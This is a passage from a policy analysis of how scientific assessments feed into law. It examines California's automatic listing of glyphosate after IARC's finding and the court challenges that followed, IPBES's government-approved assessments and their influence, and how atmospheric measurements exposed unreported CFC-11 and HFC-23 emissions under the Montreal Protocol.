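|---|---|---|
| Proposition 65 | Automatic listing, if the evidence is sufficient | Nobody about the listing; a business can prove that its own exposure poses no significant risk |
| US workplace rule before 2012 | Manufacturers must treat the chemical as a carcinogen or potential carcinogen | Nobody |
| US workplace rule since 2012 | Manufacturers must report the finding and may adopt it | The manufacturer |
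| EU classification | None by itself | The EU's scientific committee and the Commission |

The current US workplace rule is the easiest to defend when scientists disagree, because the manufacturer only has to report what IARC found. It also gives the least protection if the manufacturer is wrong, because the manufacturer decides how to classify a product it sells.

### Why regulators disagreed about glyphosate

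IARC assessed whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard and did not estimate the risk, which is what regulators assess. People often cite this difference to explain the disagreement, but it is only part of the explanation, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also rejected the hazard finding. In 2017 the EPA concluded that the data did not support a carcinogenic process for glyphosate, and in 2019 it repeated that the chemical was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". The EU's Risk Assessment Committee, which classifies hazards, found in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify a cancer classification. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years in November 2023. Regulators in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea also found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer.

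One real difference was the choice of studies. EPA complained in 2018 that IARC had considered only a subset of the studies that EPA had evaluated. It also objected to IARC's use of tests for genetic damage in worms, fish and reptiles, according to a federal appeals court's judgment in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (9th Cir. 2023). IARC had already defended its approach in 2016, arguing that many regulators relied mainly on industry studies that outsiders could not examine, while its own groups used publicly available evidence. Leaving out unpublished studies can discard good evidence, but including them means trusting data that a company with a stake in the result paid for and that independent scientists have been unable to check.

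The assessors also interpreted some of the same evidence differently. IARC's group relied on four animal studies that OEHHA had already reviewed, directly or through summaries, when it decided that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. Monsanto counted 17 analyses by other groups that attributed the small number of tumours in the rodents to something other than glyphosate. Even with identical data, experts can disagree about whether a few extra tumours were caused by the chemical or by chance. The EU's food safety agency assessed glyphosate alone, whereas IARC also considered studies of the mixtures that farmers and gardeners spray.

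EPA also criticised IARC's procedure for lacking outside peer review, transparency and public comment. IARC regards the meeting as peer review, since the whole group checks the drafts. It also issues calls for data and publishes a list of participants and their interests, which partly addresses the complaint about transparency. The public still cannot formally comment on a draft, although it usually can before an American agency adopts a rule.

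In June 2022 the Ninth Circuit struck down the human health part of EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate because the evidence did not adequately support it, as the California Attorney General's *NAWG et al v. Rob Bonta et al Appellant Supp. Brief* (2022) recounts. The court did not find that glyphosate causes cancer, but California could now argue that the main American assessment on the other side was weaker than it had seemed.

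### State courts accept the delegation

Monsanto sued in January 2016 to stop the listing. The company argued in its complaint that California had given lawmaking power to an "unelected, undemocratic, unaccountable, and foreign body". The trial court dismissed the case in March 2017, and OEHHA listed glyphosate on 7 July. The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal on 19 April 2018. In August the state's Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the campaign group NRDC's *California Supreme Court Denies Hearing for Monsanto Challenge to Prop 65*.

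California lawmakers may not delegate basic policy choices, but they may let another body determine a fact on which a law depends if they give adequate directions and guard against abuse. The California Court of Appeal found that voters had made the policy choice in 1986, when they decided that people should receive warnings about carcinogens. IARC only determines which chemicals that decision covers. In an earlier case, a court had refused to read a state law as automatically adopting future model building codes. The Court of Appeal distinguished that case because a new building code creates new rules, while an IARC classification brings another chemical under an existing rule.

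The court compared the arrangement with a case about a proposed law in the city of Alhambra that tied firefighters' pay to the rates in neighbouring Los Angeles County. Alhambra had no say over those rates, but the county had its own reasons not to set them too high. The judges thought IARC had a similar incentive to be careful, because its reputation and funding depend on sound science. The comparison is imperfect because the county has to pay its own firefighters the rates it sets, whereas IARC bears none of the cost when a business in California has to print a warning.

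The more persuasive safeguard was the exemption for exposures that pose no significant risk. The court reasoned that even an arbitrary classification could not lead to penalties if a business could show that its product was safe enough. Monsanto had made allegations about IARC's glyphosate group, including one about possible ties between the group's lead scientist and lawyers who sue companies. Given the exemption, the court considered these allegations irrelevant to its assessment of the safeguards in California's law.

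The court also rejected the argument that IARC had been able to veto OEHHA's earlier conclusions. Voters had deliberately created overlapping routes, any one of which could put a chemical on the list, because they thought state agencies were failing to protect them. If OEHHA could overrule IARC, voters would again depend on the kind of agency they distrusted.

### Federal courts block the warning

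Farm groups and companies, including Monsanto, brought a different challenge in federal court in November 2017. They argued that the warning violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make people express a message. On 26 February 2018, more than four months before the warnings were due, the court temporarily barred California's attorney general from enforcing the warning requirement for glyphosate. It made the order permanent in June 2020, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it two to one on 7 November 2023.

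American governments can fairly easily require businesses to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". For anything else, they must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial public interest and does not burden speech more than necessary. California proposed one wording after another in the hope of qualifying for the easier test:

| Wording | Why the courts rejected it |
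|---|---|
| Glyphosate is "known to the State of California to cause cancer" | Correct under the law's definition of "known", but misleading to ordinary consumers |
| California law lists it as causing cancer (2018) | Essentially the same message |
| The same, adding that IARC found a hazard and that EPA had tentatively found none (2018) | Suggests that scientific opinion is evenly divided or favours IARC |
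| A longer text giving IARC's grades for the evidence and EPA's contrary conclusion | Still presents glyphosate as a known carcinogen |
| OEHHA's special glyphosate warning (2022) | Still gives the overall message that glyphosate is unsafe |

The attorney general had earlier refused to accept wording similar to the third version because it would "dilute" the warning. When he later offered the third version himself, the judge pointed out that he had changed his position. This shows a problem with using a list to trigger a warning. A substance is either on the list or not, and every qualification that makes the warning more accurate also makes it less likely to influence anyone.

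The Ninth Circuit held that a statement calling something carcinogenic is controversial unless a strong scientific consensus supports it. The warning therefore had to meet the harder test, and it failed. The majority saw little public benefit in making sellers warn of a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*). California could instead spread IARC's view through its own advertisements or publish the information online.

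Judge Mary Schroeder dissented. She would at least have let the lower court consider the 2022 warning first, and she saw a strong reason to reconsider the scientific record. She also thought the majority had judged the warning by its general impression instead of the accuracy of its statements. This objection has some weight, because a warning that correctly describes a scientific dispute isn't false merely because the dispute exists.

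The two sets of courts answered different legal questions, so their rulings don't formally conflict, but their reasoning is at odds. A finding by one recognised body is enough under Proposition 65, whatever other agencies think, yet the federal ruling means that widespread disagreement among those agencies can prevent the state from enforcing the warning. The federal court has in effect added a condition that voters did not include in Proposition 65. According to a commentary on the legal site JD Supra, companies will probably cite the ruling when they contest other chemicals on the list.

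The order stops California from enforcing the warning for glyphosate, but it does not remove the chemical from the list or invalidate the Labor Code route.

### Pesticide labels after *Monsanto v. Durnell*

IARC's finding had also encouraged people with cancer to sue Monsanto for failing to warn them. Their claims relied on state law, but EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. Courts disagreed on whether federal law blocked such claims, and the US Supreme Court took up the question in the case of John Durnell. Durnell, a Missouri man, had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a jury had awarded him $1.25 million.

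On 25 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). The federal pesticide law prohibits states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that EPA decides which warnings a label needs and that manufacturers must then use the label it approves. A jury verdict that punishes a company for leaving out another warning therefore imposes a different requirement.

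Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She saw Durnell's claim as equivalent to the federal rule, because federal law itself prohibits a pesticide label that lacks a necessary warning. In her view, EPA's approval of a label did not create a separate requirement. The justices disagreed mainly about whether an expert agency's approval settles which warnings the law requires. The majority treated it as doing so, while the dissent would have let a jury find that the approved label fell short.

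According to the law firm alert *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), the ruling blocks claims that a label should have included a health warning that EPA had assessed and found unnecessary. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, thinks the ruling may significantly limit liability in pending cases nationwide. Experts had said before the decision that a win for Monsanto could significantly limit liability in tens of thousands of lawsuits, according to WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*. Claims that a pesticide doesn't work are different, because EPA's approval of a label does not cover effectiveness.

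Although the case did not concern Proposition 65, that law exempts businesses from warnings that federal law overrides. The decision therefore probably prevents California from requiring a cancer warning on the label of any pesticide for which EPA has judged one unnecessary. It could also block label warnings for atrazine, which IARC placed in Group 2A in 2025. States can still restrict how people use a pesticide or ban it, so a state that takes IARC's finding on glyphosate seriously can ban the product even though it cannot require a cancer warning on the label.

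Durnell also argued that evidence of harm may emerge after EPA has approved a label. The majority answered that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, that anyone can petition EPA, and that the agency must review each pesticide every 15 years. That interval is long compared with the Montreal Protocol's four years, but EPA can act sooner, as it did with glyphosate after IARC's classification. Its cancer review committee reported on 1 October 2015, less than seven months after the IARC working group met, and a longer paper followed in December 2017. IARC's finding prompted a federal review that no rule required, but did not change the label.

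Giving the power to a domestic agency doesn't end the argument about delegation either. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but questioned whether Congress could lawfully give EPA so much power to write rules for labels. Monsanto had raised a similar objection to IARC.

### How much time the automatic reference saved

California didn't need a new law or a new scientific assessment for glyphosate, but the process was still slow:

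| Date | Event | Months after IARC's finding |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | IARC classifies glyphosate | 0 |
| 4 September 2015 | OEHHA announces that it will list it | 6 |
| 7 July 2017 | The listing takes effect | 28 |
| 26 February 2018 | A federal court blocks the warning duty | 35 |
| 7 July 2018 | Warnings would have become compulsory | 40 |
| 7 November 2023 | The Ninth Circuit upholds the permanent ban | 104 |

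Monsanto's state lawsuit was before the trial court for 14 of the 22 months between the announcement and the listing. Even if no federal judge had intervened, the duty would have started 40 months after the finding, about twice the usual lag for a Montreal Protocol adjustment. Glyphosate was exceptionally valuable, so the delay is weak evidence about chemicals that no company thinks worth defending in court. For those chemicals, automatic listing can spare the state a separate scientific dispute over each one.

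Governments can also move faster without an automatic link. In July 2009 IARC placed ultraviolet tanning devices in Group 1. Brazil's health regulator cited the finding when it banned cosmetic sunbeds less than four months later. Tanning businesses challenged the ban in court, but the science was much less contested than for glyphosate. The regulator already had the power to ban sunbeds and was willing to use it. Most countries had the same finding but did not ban them. An automatic link is most useful where officials would otherwise do nothing. But it can also impose a duty that the state's own scientists would not have recommended, which gives companies a good argument to use in court.

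Letting other laws act on a finding also affects the experts. Whether a working group calls the animal evidence limited or sufficient can determine whether a chemical joins California's list, so companies with a lot at stake have a reason to examine each member's past work and connections, as Monsanto did. Monsanto also complained that because IARC insists it has no policy role, members could underestimate the effects of their decisions. But experts who kept those effects in mind might demand stronger evidence for a profitable chemical than for an obscure one, and the classification would no longer measure only the strength of the evidence.

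California could reduce some of this pressure on IARC by letting OEHHA review each classification before listing the chemical. The state would then have to defend its own scientific judgement, and federal courts might be more willing to uphold a warning that a regulator had confirmed. But given its two earlier assessments, OEHHA would probably not have listed glyphosate, and voters adopted automatic listing so that a state agency could not keep a chemical off the list.

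## Having governments approve the findings: IPBES

Governments choose the topic of an IPBES assessment, approve the outline, nominate most of the authors and negotiate the summary sentence by sentence. This makes it hard for them to dismiss a finding the way Monsanto could dismiss IARC's on glyphosate, as the work of a foreign body over which Californians had no control. However, no law requires governments to act on the summary they have agreed to.

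### From request to approval

IPBES adopted its current procedure in January 2015. Between meetings of the Plenary, a panel of 25 experts oversees the science and a Bureau of ten regional representatives oversees the administration.

| Stage | What experts do | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The expert panel ranks proposed topics with the Bureau | Propose topics, directly or through treaties, and choose among them |
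| Scoping | Draft an outline with chapters, policy questions and costs | Approve or reject the outline |
| Author selection | The expert panel picks the authors | Nominate about 80% of those picked; organisations nominate the rest |
| First review | Outside experts comment on the draft chapters | Receive a copy for information |
| Second review | Outside experts comment on the revised chapters and a draft summary | Comment on both, with one set of comments per country |
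| Plenary | Authors defend the text and advise on changes | Approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters |

An IPBES assessment usually takes three years according to the IPBES guide, or four according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Lead authors are expected to spend about 15% of their working time on it, and co-chairs 25–30%.

Governments have tried to speed this up with a fast-track procedure, which has a simpler scoping stage and one round of outside review instead of two. The business assessment was the first to use it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the assessment took a little more than two years, but that figure evidently leaves out the wait before the work began. Measured from the approval of its outline, the assessment took 43 months, one month longer than each of two ordinary assessments that governments approved in December 2024. One covered the links between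 biodiversity, water, food and health (the "nexus" assessment), and the other the underlying causes of biodiversity loss and how societies could change them.

The schedule of meetings adds further delay. A fast-track assessment on monitoring biodiversity should be finished in 2026, but the Plenary will not meet to consider it until the second half of 2027. Governments have also given themselves an extra chance to review that assessment and the one on spatial planning, which takes some of the time the fast track was meant to save.

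### What governments can and cannot change

Approval of the summary requires consensus, so a single government can delay agreement on a sentence. But the summary has to agree with the chapters. The lead experts sit on the podium, where they explain the evidence and advise whether a proposed change fits it. Governments can send written comments beforehand, but the authors do not revise the draft in response, so a delegate who wants a change has to ask for it at the meeting.

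Governments have much less control over the chapters. The Plenary accepts them without debating each line, and by doing so agrees that they give "a comprehensive and balanced view of the subject matter". The senior authors remain responsible for the content. After acceptance, they may make only minor editorial corrections and the changes needed to match the approved summary.

Governments may not put anything in the summary that contradicts the chapters, but the authors later edit the chapters to reflect the governments' changes to the summary. So if a change distorts the evidence, the authors' best chance to stop it is during the meeting. Outsiders can check for distortions later, because IPBES publishes the reviewed drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

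The authors also label each key finding with one of four confidence terms. "Well established" means plenty of evidence and high agreement among experts, while "established but incomplete" means good agreement based on limited evidence. "Unresolved" findings have plenty of evidence but little agreement, and "inconclusive" ones have little of either. A delegate who wants to weaken a well-established finding therefore has to argue against a published judgement of the evidence as well as the wording.

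IPBES findings can come close to advice. The summary of the 2016 pollination assessment concludes that better regulation of the movement of managed bees and other pollinators "can limit the spread of parasites and pathogens". This describes the effect of better regulation without recommending that ministers adopt it.

### What approval buys and what it costs

A government cannot easily dismiss a text that its own delegates approved. In contrast, governments gave no standing to a report they had not negotiated, from a 2021 workshop on biodiversity and climate change sponsored by IPBES and the IPCC. The Plenary thanked the organisers but did not welcome the report or even take note of it, according to *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025).

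Governments approve the IPCC's summaries in a similar way. One climate expert interviewed for *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* thought science had made "loss and damage" (the harm that climate change does to vulnerable countries) a politically viable subject, even though some politicians were uncomfortable with it. This is one participant's view, but it fits the idea that governments find it hard to reject a concept they have accepted in an assessment.

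Approving the findings does not stop a government from leaving IPBES. The United States was a founding member, but on 7 January 2026 President Trump directed its withdrawal from IPBES and 65 other international organisations, according to the Mail & Guardian. Dialogue Earth reports that IPBES had received no formal notice when its chair, David Obura, responded to the news. In February he still described the withdrawal as an intention. He told members that the platform needed another $2.5 million a year to close its funding gap. Before the announcement, Stott and colleagues had warned that the platform's reserves would run out in about 2028.

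Government approval takes time and sometimes makes the wording vaguer. In the negotiations on the business assessment, some governments wanted to show how much harmful public subsidy and private investment particular sectors received. Others strongly opposed this. The governments could all accept a more general message, that businesses now work under conditions that do not always fit with "a just and sustainable future". This is milder than the language of IPBES's executive secretary, who spoke at the same meeting of the depletion of the systems that sustain life.

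Government approval doesn't always weaken the text. Governments disputed how to describe companies' responsibility for their effects on nature, but the final summary states that all businesses have this responsibility. At members' repeated request, the summary also covers alternatives to conventional economic growth, including the circular economy and degrowth. Some participants hoped the assessment would help legitimise these alternatives.

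Getting governments' approval seems to be getting harder. Participants found the 2024 meeting in Namibia more difficult than any before it, especially the talks on the nexus assessment. Governments were negotiating two summaries at the same time, and small delegations struggled to follow both. People whom Stott and colleagues consulted said that approvals were becoming more adversarial and that governments were challenging some of the scientific findings. When the Plenary next considers two summaries, in 2027, it is expected to take them one after the other.

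### What followed the pollination assessment

Governments approved the pollination assessment in Kuala Lumpur in February 2016. The assessment found that many wild bees and butterflies were declining in north-western Europe and North America, and that data for other regions were too sparse for general conclusions. The number of managed honey bee hives was rising worldwide.

Many governments were already working to protect pollinators, so a list of protective measures would greatly exaggerate the assessment's influence. The table separates the main measures.

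| Measure | Date | Legal duty? | Connection with the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Pollinators Initiative, under the biodiversity convention | 2000 | No | Already under way; governments adopted a new action plan in 2018, after the assessment |
| EU restrictions on three neonicotinoid insecticides | 2013, extended in 2018 | Yes | Already under way, based on reviews by the EU's food safety agency |
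| National strategies in England and the United States | 2014 and 2015 | No | Earlier than the assessment |
| Decision on pollinators by the parties to the biodiversity convention | December 2016 | No | Direct response |
| Coalition of the Willing on Pollinators, led by the Netherlands | December 2016 | No | Direct response |
| EU Pollinators Initiative | June 2018 | No | One of several influences |
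| EU requirement to reverse the decline of pollinators by 2030 | August 2024 | Yes | Indirect at most |

The direct responses came within ten months, faster than a typical Montreal Protocol adjustment. But countries joined the coalition voluntarily, and the convention's decision encouraged governments to act without requiring them to. The insecticide restrictions did bind companies, but they came from an EU law that lets regulators withdraw or restrict a pesticide's approval. The EU's own agency supplied the scientific assessment, and the first restrictions came more than two years before IPBES finished its report.

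### From the Global Assessment to the Kunming-Montreal framework

In May 2019 governments approved the Global Assessment, the platform's first worldwide report on the state of nature. In December 2022, 43 months later, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. The pandemic delayed the adoption by about two years.

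The Global Assessment's clearest influence was on what the targets cover. Its authors ranked the five direct causes of biodiversity loss with the largest effects worldwide:

1. Changes in the use of land and sea
2. Direct exploitation, such as fishing and hunting
3. Climate change
4. Pollution
5. Invasive species

The framework has targets for each of them. For example, Target 3 deals with protected areas, Target 5 with the harvesting and trade of wild species, and Target 6 with invasive species. Stott and colleagues single out the assessment's account of the causes as an input to the framework.

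The assessment's best-known finding was that about a million species face extinction. The framework cites the Global Assessment in its opening paragraphs, and its Target 4 calls for urgent action to halt human-caused extinction of threatened species.

The assessment had less influence on how demanding the targets are. Target 3 calls for protecting 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. Conservation scientists and a coalition of governments had campaigned for that figure, which IPBES had not recommended. Governments also negotiated the aim of cutting harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year. Experts who may not prescribe policy can explain why subsidies damage nature, but governments decide how much to cut.

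The targets are only weakly binding, mainly because of how governments adopted them. The framework is a decision by the convention's parties, who cannot tighten each other's legal duties by a vote as parties to the Montreal Protocol can. Most of the targets are also global, with no fixed share for each country. If the world protects only 25% of its land and sea by 2030, it will miss Target 3, but no particular country will have broken a rule.

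The convention itself requires each party to have a national biodiversity strategy, but only "in accordance with its particular conditions and capabilities", which gives governments wide discretion over the contents. The parties had asked one another to update their strategies in line with the framework by their October 2024 meeting in Colombia, but fewer than a quarter had done so when the meeting ended.

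The European Union went further. Stott and colleagues report that the Global Assessment also informed the EU's biodiversity strategy. In that strategy, published in May 2020, the European Commission promised a law with binding targets for restoring nature. The law entered into force in August 2024, 63 months after governments approved the assessment, and includes the pollinator requirement in the table above. IPBES deserves only part of the credit, because lawmakers also drew on much other evidence and the law had to survive a fierce political fight.

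IPBES assessments have had a more direct legal effect on the control of invasive species. EU law bans the import, sale and release of species on an official list, and Stott and colleagues report that the assessments have prompted updates to the list. The EU still has to assess each species before listing it, but the existing bans apply to any species it adds, so IPBES findings could lead to new bans without a new law.

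Sometimes the assessment comes too late for the main decision. The convention's parties raised the idea of an assessment on business in 2018 and adopted a target on business in December 2022, more than three years before IPBES approved the summary. Governments can still use the assessment to decide how to meet the target. The second Global Assessment is due in 2028, and the Plenary will meet in the second half of that year, about two years before the 2030 deadline. The assessment will therefore probably influence the framework's replacement more than the framework itself.

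### How much influence reviewers found

Two panels of outside experts have reviewed the platform at its request. The first worked from June 2018 to February 2019 and used surveys, interviews, document reviews and studies of citations and media coverage. According to *The 2019 review of IPBES and future priorities* (Stevance, Bridgewater and colleagues, 2019), which summarises the results, IPBES had largely established its scientific credibility but still struggled to influence policy. Its support for policymakers, mostly an online catalogue of tools, was the least successful of its four functions. Policymakers typically became involved only near the end of an assessment.

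The second panel, whose report Stott and colleagues wrote, worked from March to October 2025. It analysed 195 survey responses and consulted more than 110 people in interviews and group discussions. Of those who answered the question, 89% rated IPBES well for scientific independence and credibility, and 88% for policy relevance. These figures deserve some caution because the survey went to people who already followed or worked with IPBES. Only 56% of authors and early-career fellows considered the review of drafts effective, compared with 73% of respondents overall.

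The panel also looked at TRACK, a database where governments and others can report cases in which an assessment had some effect. It held 617 entries in October 2025. The panel's examples of influence include Japan, which cites IPBES assessments when its cabinet approves the national biodiversity strategy, and a South Korean institute that turns the findings into projects for ministries. But reporting is voluntary, and the panel concluded that the database could not measure influence systematically.

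Neither review could establish what governments would have done without the assessments. In February 2026 the Plenary adopted new indicators, including the number of policies that explicitly refer to or apply IPBES findings. This number will be easier to measure than influence, but a government can cite an assessment to support a decision it had already made, or act on a finding without citing it.

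### Informing without obliging anyone to respond

IPBES was set up to inform decisions, like the UN's new scientific panel on AI, so it hasn't failed just because its reports don't trigger laws. There are good reasons for this limited role. A tonne of CFCs damages the ozone layer wherever it escapes, but the best way to protect a wetland or a forest depends on the place. Stevance and colleagues note that the people who manage biodiversity often work locally, where a single worldwide rule could fit badly. IPBES also argues that findings are more relevant to scientists and policymakers when they present the range of views without prescribing a policy. And governments with opposed interests may agree on the facts more readily when agreement doesn't commit them to anything.

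Stevance and colleagues accept the principle but think IPBES can apply it too cautiously. They argue that IPBES should not exclude knowledge that could inform a choice more directly, and that experts should assess a full range of options, including politically unpopular ones. They also want policymakers to help design assessments from the start. These changes could make the reports more useful, but a government could still ignore a report that answered its exact question.

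A duty to respond would address that problem without requiring the experts to recommend anything. Under the Montreal Protocol, TEAP stays out of policy, but the parties must review their controls. The biodiversity convention's scientific advisory body already has a set procedure for considering IPBES reports in detail. The convention's parties could add a deadline by which each government must state what it will do about the main findings, or why it will do nothing. They would also need to coordinate timetables with IPBES. Stott and colleagues found that IPBES reports do not always fit the convention's schedule, and that IPBES's independence limits how far the convention can shape them.

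Attaching legal duties directly to the findings would be riskier. Governments already spend days arguing over sentences that have no legal effect. If a finding could trigger a restriction on farming or fishing, any government that opposed the restriction could use the consensus rule to block or weaken the finding. Letting the experts settle the final wording would prevent this, but it would also make it easier for governments to disown the result.

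## Checking results and reopening decisions: CFC-11 and HFC-23

A legal duty changes little if the people it binds ignore it and nobody finds out. When the ozone panels projected how fast chlorine would fall after each round of controls, they assumed every country would comply. Only new measurements could show whether countries did. Experts therefore also have to check the results after a decision is made, so that governments learn whether a rule is working and can act if it isn't.

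Governments usually learn about compliance from the companies they regulate. The Montreal Protocol is unusual because scientists can compare what countries report with what is in the atmosphere. They can do this because most of the gases it controls stay in the air for years and have no significant natural source.

### Two estimates of the same emissions

The bottom-up estimate starts with the figures that countries report to the treaty's secretariat each year. Experts add estimates for sources outside those figures, such as the "bank", the gas still trapped in old refrigerators and insulating foam.

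The top-down estimate starts with air samples from remote stations and uses a simple balance:

*emissions in a year = change in the amount in the air + amount that breaks down in the air*

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 to make foam. In 2016, the atmosphere held about 5.2 million tonnes of it. A molecule lasts about 57.5 years on average, so some 90,000 tonnes broke down each year. But the total was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so roughly 67,000 tonnes were entering the air each year.

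This method doesn't rely on anyone's honesty, but it depends on the assumed lifetime of the gas and on how winds move it between layers of the atmosphere. It also gives only a global total, without showing who released the gas.

### CFC-11: new production after the ban

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, and the worldwide phase-out was complete by 2010. After that, emissions should have come from the bank of CFC-11 in existing foams and equipment, and gradually declined. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen instead.

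The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by mid-2017 it was falling only half as fast. The difference in concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most emissions occur, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by 50%. Samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii were evidence that emissions had increased in eastern Asia. Levels of several industrial gases from that region had risen and fallen together at Mauna Loa every autumn since 2009, and CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern after 2012.

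Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual CFC-11 emissions had increased by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25%. They warned that unusual winds might account for as much as half of the increase. After correction for the winds, average annual emissions in 2014–2018 were still 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes above the 2008–2012 average. Old foam was an unlikely explanation, because the gas stored in it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Emissions in the United States were falling, even though demolition of old buildings there should have released some of the gas. The most plausible remaining source was unreported new production.

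More than five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication. Some of that delay was hard to avoid. CFC-11 had also declined more slowly than forecast between 2002 and 2012, and scientists later found that changes in the winds explained part of the gap. If they had announced illegal production at the first discrepancy, they could easily have been wrong.

The response was much faster. In November 2018 the parties asked their panels to investigate and encouraged governments to look for the source. China began inspections late that year, continued them in 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. In May 2019 researchers published an analysis of measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, close enough to pick up polluted air from the Chinese mainland. In an article for Dialogue Earth, they explained that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year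 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The region's emissions had more than doubled, accounting for at least 40–60% of the global increase, and nobody has traced the rest. Investigations on the ground by a campaign group and the *New York Times* also pointed to continued production.

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. The decline came before the pandemic slowed industry, and eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of it (± 30 percentage points). Its timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked, although the measurements can't separate their effects. Chinese inspectors had found far too little CFC-11 to explain the emissions. Without the air samples, governments would have had to judge the crackdown by inspection reports that seemed to show a minor problem.

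The parties didn't need a new control, since the phase-out already covered this production. But enforcement could not undo all the damage, because manufacturers had probably used most of the gas to make insulating foam, which releases it slowly. By the start of 2020, the unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank of CFC-11 held in foam and other products. This will add less than 60 parts per trillion of chlorine to the atmosphere, compared with about 300 by 2100 if production had kept emissions at their 2002–2016 average.

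### HFC-23: a gap that nobody can explain

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required its parties to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable". The Daily Climate's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* calls this wording vague.

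HFC-23 emissions peaked at 17,300 ± 800 tonnes in 2019, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024), and then fell to about 14,000 tonnes. Known sources account for far less than that. The table uses estimates from TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), which covers the most recent years with data.

| Source of HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
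|---|---|
| Countries' reports on plants that make HCFCs and HFCs (2024) | 1,003 |
| Production of chemicals for Teflon-like plastics | 100–1,000 |
| Waste and products leaving HCFC-22 plants | 10–1,000 |
| Other known sources, including electronics, refrigeration and fire protection | about 410–520 |
| Total from known sources | about 1,500–3,500 |
| Emissions inferred from the atmosphere (2024) | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

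TEAP puts the difference at around 10,000 tonnes a year and concludes that uncertainty in either estimate is too small to explain it. Reactions in the air can turn other gases into HFC-23, but they produce less than about 200 tonnes. At the warming rate above, 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 is equivalent to 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The countries that reported how much HFC-23 their plants generated gave a total of about 23,800 tonnes for 2024. According to the emissions reports, only about 4% of that reached the air. The missing 10,000 tonnes would be another 42% of the total generated, so TEAP asks whether countries' reports include every source.

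A plant can follow its permit and report zero HFC-23 emissions while still releasing the gas. If an operator tests the main vent four times a year and the gas is going to the incinerator each time, the tests find nothing, although the plant may release HFC-23 whenever the incinerator is shut down. Some HFC-23 also leaves in the hydrochloric acid that the plant sells and later escapes from a customer's tank. TEAP calculates that this could add about 700 tonnes of emissions a year worldwide if the acid contained 0.02% HFC-23 and plants did nothing to remove it. Only inspections at individual plants could confirm what is happening, and TEAP has no power to carry them out.

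The Daily Climate reports that scientists traced 40% of 2023 HFC-23 emissions to eastern China, which would be about 5,600 tonnes. China reported 902 tonnes from its plants that year. Adding every other known source in the world would bring the total to only about 3,400 tonnes. Poor measurement at the plants could explain the gap, so it doesn't prove that anyone falsified a report. In December 2025 China issued a standard method for HCFC-22 plants to calculate their HFC-23 emissions. It took effect in March 2026, so we can't tell from the 2024 figures whether it helps.

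NRDC dates the start of the gap to just after 2014, when reported emissions dropped sharply but observed emissions did not. A UN carbon market had been paying factories to destroy HFC-23, and the market for those credits ended in 2015. The loss of these payments may help explain the gap, but TEAP told governments that any connection would be speculative.

Plants can be checked independently. When the treaty's Multilateral Fund pays to control HFC-23, it requires independent verification before a country requests the next instalment. Mexico, which has such a project, reported emissions of about 129 tonnes in 2021 and less than a kilogram in 2024. The verification makes the 2024 figure more credible than a report of zero emissions from a plant that nobody outside the company has checked.

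### Five years of asking for more analysis

Governments have adopted a decision on HFC-23 at every annual meeting since 2022, mostly to ask the panels for another report. By November 2025, some delegates were questioning the purpose of repeating the request, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). One delegation wanted the panels to look in more detail at the discrepancy in eastern China, but others objected to naming a region. The final text omitted the region and invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to describe their methods voluntarily. China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information.

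The panels reported again in 2026 and still could not explain the gap. According to the Ozone Secretariat, in November the parties encouraged one another to share emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements and any related analysis, and asked the science panel for further work. The sharing is voluntary, and the secretariat's summary mentions no new duty to inspect a plant, improve a plant's measurements or explain a discrepancy.

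Caution is partly justified because scientists have not traced all the emissions, and a government that accused the wrong country could damage the cooperation the treaty depends on. Observed emissions have also fallen since 2019. But more analysis of the same incomplete reports is unlikely to reveal what individual plants release.

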